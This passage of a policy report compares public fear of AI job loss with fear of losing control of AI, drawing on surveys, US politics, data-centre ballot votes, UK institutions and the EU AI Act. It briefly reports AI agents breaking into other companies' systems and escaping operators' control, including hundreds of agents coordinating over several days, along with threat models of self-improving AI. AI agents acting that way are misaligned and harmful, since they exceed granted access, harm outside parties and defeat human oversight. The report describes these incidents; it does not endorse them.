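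Anthropic's respondents were also unrepresentative of the world's population. All of them used Claude and had volunteered to talk about it, and nearly half lived in North America or Western Europe. This could bias the figure for existential risk in either direction, because Claude users are more likely than most people to have encountered the arguments about extinction, but they also like AI enough to use it.

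The interview itself may have lowered the figure. Someone who has just described wanting to leave work earlier to see her children is likely to answer the next question by naming something that might prevent it, such as a boss who expects twice the output. Anthropic acknowledges that starting with positive visions may have kept people focused on the positive. People may also speak differently about AI when the interviewer is an AI.

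Regional differences among these users resemble those in the job surveys. The share concerned about jobs and the economy ranged from 15.9 per cent in Central Asia to 24.6 per cent in North America, and was 18.2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic found that respondents in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Latin America tended to raise abstract concerns, including existential risk, less often. In sub-Saharan Africa 18 per cent voiced no concern at all, compared with 8 per cent in North America.

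### How the question changes the answer

Surveys get the highest figures when they ask people whether they agree with the 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll in July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses this poll as a benchmark. The poll's figure is more than ten times the share of Claude users who raised existential risk unprompted.

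Differences in date and population presumably explain part of the gap, but the two tasks also differ a great deal. Respondents can agree with the statement and also agree that other problems, such as cancer and crime, should be priorities. Agreement is also weak evidence of personal fear, because the statement is about what the world should do, and people can want protection against a risk they think is very unlikely.

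Kestin and Soares asked the same people whether the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority and how probable they thought such an outcome was. In March 2026 they twice surveyed the audience of a public talk that Soares gave at Harvard University, based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the 89 people who completed both surveys agreed that the risk should be a global priority, while 57 per cent gave a probability of 40 per cent or higher that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

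The other 43 per cent gave a lower probability, but at most 7 per cent of the audience did not call the risk a priority. At least 36 per cent therefore thought catastrophe was less likely than not and also wanted the world to treat it like nuclear war. These views are consistent, because even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be a very good reason to act.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
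|---|---|---|
| Should reducing extinction risk be a global priority? | 1,001 US voters, 2023 | 70% agreed |
| The same | 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% agreed |
| The same | 89 people at the Harvard talk, 2026 | 93% agreed |
| How likely is extinction or severe disempowerment? | The same 89 people | Median answer 40–60% |
| Nearly the same | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median answer 5% |
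| Could AI develop in ways contrary to your vision or values? | 80,508 Claude users, 2025 | 6.7% raised existential risk |

Different groups can also respond very differently to the same wording. Harvard undergraduates agreed with the priority statement far less often than American voters had a year earlier, and the people who came to hear Soares agreed far more often than either group. For probability estimates, the result also depends on which average is reported. The AI researchers' median was 5 per cent, but their mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave much higher numbers.

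Extinction and loss of control usually rank lower when people are asked to weigh them against other AI risks. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans were most concerned about misinformation, job displacement and data privacy, and fewer were concerned about risks to human civilisation. The terms used in a poll can also affect how much fear of losing control people report. According to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, 51 per cent of respondents had confidence in "narrow" AI such as translation software and spam filters, but confidence fell when people heard the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence".

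Some findings hold across different question wordings. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. The percentages depended heavily on whether a survey offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent of Americans chose in a recent Pew Research Center survey. The ranking of the two fears in the United States may also hold across wordings, because job loss ranks above extinction or loss of control in several differently designed studies, though the size of the gap is unknown. Most other countries have too few studies to check whether the order holds.

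Opinions about loss of control may also be easy to change. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the Harvard audience's median probability estimate rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience was small and self-selected, there was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Still, if newcomers change their minds this easily, a poll in a country that has barely discussed the subject may not predict what its people will think after a few months of news coverage.

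### Do the same people hold both fears?

Dreksler and colleagues found that many people in existing surveys have both positive and negative feelings about AI. Gallup had planned to ask people whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, but so many gave mixed answers that it switched to separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. In Gallup's test interviews, one South African said of AI, "This thing is gonna kill us", and was uneasy about what it would do to jobs in his country, but he also proudly called ChatGPT his company's 15th employee.

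The nine-country survey gives some indirect evidence that the two fears go together. Combining four risk statements into one measure makes sense only if people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. Researchers usually check this with a reliability coefficient, α, which rises with the average correlation r between the items. For four items with similar variances,

r = α / (4 − 3α).

A common minimum for α is 0.7, which implies an average correlation of about 0.37 among the four statements. In a hypothetical population where half the people fear job loss, half fear loss of control, and the correlation between the two fears is 0.37, about 68 per cent of those who fear job loss also fear loss of control, compared with about 32 per cent of everyone else. Two particular statements can be weakly correlated even if the average is higher. Because all four statements are worded as warnings,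 people who tend to agree with anything would raise the correlation.

Anthropic's respondents named 2.3 concerns on average, so many named more than one. If concern about jobs and concern about existential risk were unrelated, about 1.5 per cent of respondents, or 1,200 people, would have raised both. A much higher count would show that people with one concern were more likely to have the other, but Anthropic's article does not include that comparison.

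National averages are a poor substitute for data on individuals, and they show no consistent link between concern about job loss and concern about other uses of automation. In the ISSP data, Bautista and colleagues found that Filipinos were the most concerned public about job loss, driverless cars and robotic surgery. South Koreans were pessimistic about jobs but relatively at ease with the other two.

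It takes an experiment to find out whether one fear crowds out the other, because a correlation between them can't show this. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent distraction from immediate harms, which suggests that people in the United States and Britain can come to fear losing control of AI without worrying less about those harms.

A belief that AI is powerful could lead people to fear both job loss and loss of control. Someone who expects AI to outperform accountants and programmers has reason to worry about jobs and about whether anyone could stop such a system, while someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has little reason to worry about either. Consistent with this explanation, Jungherr and colleagues unexpectedly found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale for each extra point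 of perceived risk. The researchers suggest that high risk scores may partly reflect a sense that AI is important, or a belief that a country needs a dangerous technology if its rivals have it. In either case, people who fear loss of control will not necessarily want their own government to slow down.

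## How did the two concerns enter American politics?

Job loss was the most common worry about AI in every American state in late 2025. The best-known early warning from the heads of AI companies had been about human extinction, and their forecasts of mass job loss drew attention later. By late 2026 both subjects had reached Congress and the White House, but Americans' clearest votes on AI that year were about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems.

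### What worries the American public

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023. But Pew Research Center found that between 2023 and June 2026 it rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among people aged 50 to 64. The share of under-30s who are more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11 per cent in 2026.

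Worry about jobs is a likely reason. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 rose by three points. Many people in their twenties are looking for junior posts, which employers might hand to AI first. But under-30s also largely expect AI to make it harder to be creative and to connect with other people, so jobs may be only part of the reason.

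For Anthropic's Public Record survey (2026), YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025 about 20 possible harms from AI. The most common worry was job loss, with 64 per cent at least somewhat worried, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56 per cent) and misinformation (52 per cent). Democrats (67 per cent) and Republicans (62 per cent) were almost equally worried about job loss.

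Fewer people worried about AI "going rogue" than about criminals or terrorists misusing it. The share worried about rogue AI was between 25 and 50 per cent, since every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of people and only the top three worried a majority. That is several times the 6.7 per cent of Claude users who raised existential risk unprompted, probably largely because this survey listed the risk.

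Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent were worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of those who never used it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like AI may be more likely to use it. However, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more likely to be worried than those who had not gone beyond high school.

Seventy-one per cent of Americans want the government involved in developing and regulating AI, a finding that suits Anthropic, which sells AI and lobbies for its regulation. But only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

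### The gap between experts and the public

American AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on work. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. The gap was half as large on whether there would be fewer jobs, which 39 per cent of experts and 64 per cent of the public expected. Another 19 per cent of experts and 5 per cent of the public expected more jobs.

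These figures come from surveys Pew conducted in the second half of 2024, before the most recent advances in AI. The 1,013 experts were people in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. They knew the technology well, but expertise in image recognition, for example, gives no particular insight into whether insurance companies will retrain their clerks. Many of the experts also presumably earn their living from AI.

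Their optimism did not come from expecting less of AI. Stanford HAI also reports a separate panel in which the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10 per cent. (The report's opening summary gives the experts' figure as 80 per cent, apparently a misprint, since the main text puts the difference at about eight points.) Telling the public more about the pace of AI might therefore widen the gap, because people who already think AI destroys jobs are unlikely to be reassured to learn that it is arriving faster than they thought.

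### The company leaders' warnings

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which did not mention jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with many academic scientists.

Politicians were already inclined to interpret warnings about loss of control as warnings about job loss. At a Senate hearing two weeks earlier, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own biggest long-term fear.

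Two years later, in May 2025, Amodei made the most prominent forecast about jobs. He told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment, then just over 4 per cent, to between 10 and 20 per cent. Some economists have since become more worried too. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures were calling for action on economic disruption. Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting that AI would raise productivity much, told him that 10 per cent job displacement within a decade was likely. This forecast is milder than Amodei's because many displaced workers would find other jobs.

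In June 2026 Amodei and Anthropic put forward proposals on both concerns, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes. Amodei called for mandatory technical testing of the most advanced AI systems for several dangers, including loss of control. He modeled this proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Anthropic also proposed economic measures such as a larger safety net and wage insurance, which typically replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job.

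On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who included senior executives, asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter refers to pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). OpenAI backed the letter as a company, saying in a statement that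 the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

By September Amodei thought that point had come. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies had to slow down so work on the risks could keep up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

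On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The five elements, none of which deals with employment, were risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the speed limit would mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could have the power to block training or releases.

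Amodei still opposes a full pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond human understanding.

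### Are the warnings self-serving?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to supervise. Sacks objected that only large companies could absorb the fixed costs of the rules. If audits and evaluators cost a developer $50 million a year, for example, that would be 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but the entire revenue of a start-up with sales of $50 million.

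The strength of the objection depends on who has to comply. Sacks was worried about the many small custom models that businesses use, while Amodei describes his proposal as legislation for "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced systems. A law that exempted small developers would largely answer Sacks's objection, but it would also leave a gap. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

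Critics on the left are also suspicious of the companies but want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to believe that no rules are needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a better objection than the one about fixed costs. If every leading company has to slow down equally, whoever is ahead tends to stay ahead, even if start-ups are exempt.

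An older charge is that the warnings are marketing. If so, they are not working on the public or on politicians. Few Americans trust AI companies, and Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that even officials and lawmakers who favour AI saw its leaders as a political liability and wished they would stop talking about catastrophe. The warnings could still impress investors and recruits. By Amodei's own account, a reputation for caution has some commercial value, because many people joined Anthropic for its responsible practices. He writes that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.

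The best reply is that the companies have begun to accept some disadvantages. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, a short delay but one that sets a company back significantly in a close race. Scientists with no AI products to sell, including members of the UN panel, have also described the danger of losing control. Amodei may be sincere and also stand to gain. Neither would show whether the risk is real, but his interests are a good reason to let someone else write the rules.

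Sacks wants the courts to discipline AI companies through product liability, rather than a system of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In Anthropic's survey, 47 per cent of Americans chose making companies legally liable for harm as one of their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity, more than chose any other measure, while 27 per cent chose slowing development. But liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for, and it gives weak protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company many times over.

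### Parties and unions

The two parties' voters have similar worries, but their politicians blame different things. Republicans close to the White House tend to blame the warnings themselves. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and Curi reports that Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article for the conservative magazine *National Review*, that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

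Democrats more often blame the companies and their owners. Ro Khanna, a congressman from California, told Curi that people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe. After the November elections, Senator Edward Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

Some AI legislation has had support from both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year the Republican senator Josh Hawley worked with Democrats to introduce a bill on each concern. His bill with Blumenthal would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to federal tests, including for loss of control. Another, with Mark Warner, would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

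States have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, supported by Anthropic, that require developers of advanced AI to be more open about safety. But VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay.

Trade unions have mostly tried to control how employers use AI. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios cannot force them to use it. The Teamsters, whose members include lorry drivers, backed Californian bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human operator in heavy self-driving lorries. In 2025 the state's labour federation sponsored a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to sack or discipline workers. The legislature passed all three bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed them.

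These unions were defending jobs and working conditions, but their demands would also keep a person in charge of a machine's decisions. A driver in a self-driving lorry, for example, still has a job and can take the wheel. The labour movement and people who worry about passive loss of control want the same thing here, though they seldom describe it in the same words.

### The data-centre votes

Americans who fear losing their jobs to AI have had almost no opportunity to vote on the matter, but they have more say over data centres. Developers need land, permits and a great deal of electricity, and local authorities control some of these. In many places, residents can also collect signatures to force a vote. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens' initiatives accounted for more than half of the data-centre measures on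 local ballots on 3 November 2026.

Voters in 10 states favoured limits on data center development in 40 of 41 ballot measures. They passed 27 restrictive measures and rejected 13 that were favourable to development (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

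Seventeen of the measures were full or partial bans and three were six-month moratoriums, so about half stopped some construction. Nine were non-binding statements of opinion. In Perry, Ohio, voters only required developers who wanted certain tax breaks to provide financial guarantees. Mahoney overstates the result by writing that voters outside Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

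The 41 contests were also not a representative sample of the country. Measures reach the ballot where people are already arguing about a project, and four of these were rezoning proposals in one town, Wilmington, Ohio. But opposition extends beyond such places. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made data centres central to his Ohio Senate campaign and defeated the Republican incumbent, whom he called "the face of data centers".

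### Fear of AI, or of the electricity bill?

Voters mostly cited local concerns. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise and pressure on local utilities. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control and the speed of AI construction. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney also connects the votes to a longer struggle by Black communities against polluting industry in their neighbourhoods.

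The reasons people give for opposing data centres may not be their real ones, but changes in opinion over time also offer evidence. Growing fear of AI does not seem to explain why opposition rose quickly in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to a data centre in the respondent's own area rose by 12 points after March, while expectations of how AI would affect the country hardly changed.

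Pew's figures show a similar pattern. General concern about AI rose by only two points between 2025 and June 2026. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) shows that opinions of data centres worsened on every measure over roughly the same period.

| Data centres are mostly bad for… | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby residents' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
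| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

The row on jobs is ambiguous because respondents might have meant either that a data centre brings few jobs for the land it occupies or that the AI it runs will replace local workers. Even if they all meant the second, fear of job displacement would be less common than each of the three main complaints.

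Answers to open-ended questions suggest the same. In a Gallup survey described in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*, about half of opponents mentioned heavy use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and another 18 per cent who named energy. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* reports that the researcher Andy Masley reviewed several polls and concluded that local environmental and economic harms drove the opposition. In one large grid operator's area, some customers' bills had risen by as much as 76 per cent.

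Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres is partly about AI itself. When the University of Virginia researchers asked about five factors, including AI development, close to 80 per cent of both supporters and opponents had considered all five. Ordinary dislike of large industrial sites does not easily explain Gallup's figures either. About 70 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while opposition to a nuclear power station has never exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup began asking in 2001. People who dislike AI also have a good reason to talk about water at planning meetings, because a planning board can act on complaints about water but not on fears of superintelligence.

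The surveys over time explain the growth in opposition better than its initial level. A steady dislike of AI could have made people less willing to accept higher bills for its sake, even if the bills changed their votes. I can't rule that out, but the votes are good evidence of anger about local costs, weak evidence of fear about jobs and almost no evidence of fear that AI will escape human control.

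Politicians may soon make such votes harder to interpret by campaigning on several AI issues at once. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut told Curi that AI "threatens our jobs and livelihoods" and that Democrats should campaign on data centres, the AI industry's political money and the protection of workers and children. A voter who hears that message could oppose a data centre because of her electricity bill, her job or both.

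## How do Britain and the European Union debate them?

People in Britain and western Europe widely expect AI to destroy jobs, but few name it as a likely cause of human extinction. Their governments have nevertheless created more institutions and rules to deal with loss of control than with AI job displacement. Britain created a scientific institute to test the most advanced models, and the European Union (EU) put legal duties on the companies that develop them. Both rely mostly on labour law and welfare systems that predate ChatGPT to support displaced workers.

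### British worries about work

In April 2026 the polling company Opinium surveyed four groups for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026): 2,000 members of the public aged 16 and over, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students, and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with at least 11 employees. This was the first round of a survey that the university intends to repeat.

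| View | Public | Aged 16–29 | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of AI job losses | 69% | 69% | 68% | 63% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment | 57% | 56% | 55% | 37% |
| AI will create as many jobs as it eliminates, or more | 17% | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 28% | 34% | 10% |

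Employers were almost as worried as everyone else, although far fewer of them expected mass unemployment. An employer who thinks mass unemployment is unlikely can still worry about it, because people without wages buy less.

The unemployment question had no middle answer. Someone who expected AI to destroy slightly more jobs than it created had to choose between "far more", "as many or more" and "don't know", so the 57 per cent probably includes some people with a milder view. The format also seems to have reduced the share of optimistic answers. When people were asked to agree or disagree that AI would create new jobs to make up for the lost ones, 28 per cent of the public and 66 per cent of employers agreed, which is 11 and 17 points more than chose the optimistic answer when the question also offered a pessimistic one.

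Another 31 per cent of the public thought AI would eliminate jobs, but not fast enough to cause civil unrest. So about two-fifths of those who expected AI to eliminate jobs also expected unrest. That share was about half among students and less than a fifth among employers.

Of the 1,215 workers in the main sample, 69 per cent worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, but only 38 per cent worried about AI replacing them. Because the same people answered both questions, at least 31 per cent worried about the economy but not about their own job. This is firmer evidence of a gap between the two worries than the American figures, which came from separate surveys. Among graduates, 45 per cent worried about their own jobs, compared with 34 per cent of non-graduates.

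Only 26 per cent of employers thought AI would replace more than a quarter of their own entry-level roles within three years, while 44 per cent of the public expected this of entry-level roles in general. Employers know their own plans better than the public does, but they may not want to disclose them to a pollster. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 22 per cent of employers had already made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI.

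Two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and 53 per cent wanted the government to guarantee retraining for displaced workers. Two of the university's professors interpret these results differently. Elena Simperl says the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI", while Bobby Duffy sees an instinct to move more carefully. Duffy's interpretation fits the regulation figure better, though people who would accept slower development don't necessarily want it.

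### How British governments took up loss of control

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Britain also founded the AI Safety Institute. According to Meyer (2025) in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, its original aims included tackling AI-made chemical and biological weapons and the possibility of humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI.

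In February 2025 Britain's new Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The same week, at a summit in Paris, Britain declined to sign a pact on open, inclusive and ethical AI. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* described the two decisions as a hint that Britain would now pursue innovation with little regulation.

That interpretation was only partly right, because the institute kept working on loss of control under a name that suggests intelligence and police work. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that announced the new name, listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious risks, but not loss of control. In the same release, however, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. Ten days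 later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute did drop bias and freedom of speech, which Kyle assigned to other programmes.

The AI incidents of 2026 made that combination look sensible, because agents that escape their operators' control can also break into computer systems. On 7 September Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself, whose staff had deliberately given the agents internet access. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days. He thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which puts him close to the critics who blamed company conduct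 for the OpenAI incident. He also warned of a significant risk to public safety if AI advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it, and announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents with AI agents.

According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction.

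The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains the reasoning. AI companies already use AI agents to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If more capable models do more of this research, and it produces still more capable models, progress could become too fast for people to measure the risks and develop safeguards. Each generation of AI would also have more influence over the next. The institute adds that people still set the research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

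The institute was more tentative than the prime minister. In a letter to Burnham, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, but that it remained "highly uncertain" about this. It was firmer about current safety techniques, finding no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

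Burnham plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI to the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. Its four principles are that people can direct AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and that AI serves the public good. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

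Burnham linked his warning to a recent cyberattack that had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline and that he believed AI had assisted. The attack was a vivid example for MPs, but even if AI did assist it, it would be a case of misuse, not evidence that AI will escape its developers' control.

Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models, which is much weaker than requiring transparency or evaluation. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, had described the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. An institute that relies on companies' cooperation may learn more about their models than a regulator would, but it cannot stop companies from releasing them.

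### Jobs in British politics

Ministers do talk about jobs. Narayan (2026) said in October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that he shared people's anxiety about their jobs and their children's future, and he promised that the government would never leave working people to bear the burden of change. But his September statement to Parliament did not mention employment, and none of the four principles for the Manchester Compact deals with it.

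Narayan compared the present to the Industrial Revolution. He said early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. He used this history to argue for expert institutions such as the AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical specialists. But the institute tests models rather than visiting workplaces as the factory inspectors did. A modern equivalent of the 1833 inspectorate would examine how a warehouse or an insurance company uses AI on its staff.

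In 2024 the Trades Union Congress, a federation of most of Britain's large unions, published a draft bill that would make employers consult unions before using high-risk AI at work. The bill would also let workers and job applicants demand that a person review an AI system's decision about them. Like the American unions' bills, it is mainly about who makes decisions at work, and a company that consulted its staff properly could still replace them.

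### Loss of control in EU law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The original plan was to regulate uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The member states and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The Act addresses loss of control mainly in this chapter. The Act's preamble also repeats the Bletchley declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control.

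Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to test them, assess and reduce their "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

In 2025, independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice that gives the details. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Mass unemployment is not on the list. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is closer to the UN panel's definition than to the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*.

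The code has less legal force than an official EU technical standard. Regulators presume that a developer who meets such a standard complies with the corresponding duties, but they don't presume this of a developer who follows the code. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models.

EU legislators changed the Act's timetable in 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now:

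| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules in force |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, including AI in hiring and managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The rules for high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026. Legislators postponed them, partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the standards that companies would need. The duties for the most capable models stayed in force, so the delay affected protections for workers but not the provisions on loss of control.

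Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the Act demands too much and Brussels has only delayed its requirements. Someone who wanted early protection from hiring software would instead object to the delay because it postpones that protection.

European leaders have also begun to speak about control in Burnham's terms, and some did so before him. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined the leaders of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and others in signing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted mandatory testing before models are released and asked UN members to explore a new international institution. The text does not mention jobs. Neither Britain nor France was among the first signatories, but in November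 the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), whose supporters committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models.

### Workers' rights in the EU

The AI Act's rules on AI at work are mostly about fair treatment. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applications or manages workers as high-risk, and the Act already bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace. These rules apply when an employer uses AI on people. The high-risk rules for employment barely address jobs lost when an employer replaces people with AI, for example by closing a call centre and installing a chatbot.

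Employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This right is modest because it does not require employers to negotiate, and like the other high-risk rules, it does not apply until December 2027.

Older labour law gives workers more rights. A 2002 EU directive requires employers above a certain size to inform and consult staff about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. A separate directive requires consultation before collective redundancies.

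In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them within the company. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, including much workplace AI. Since 2021, the council has also been able to call in an expert at the company's expense when it has to assess AI. If the employer decides to close a call centre, the council can usually bargain over compensation but cannot forbid the closure.

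### English-speaking and western European publics

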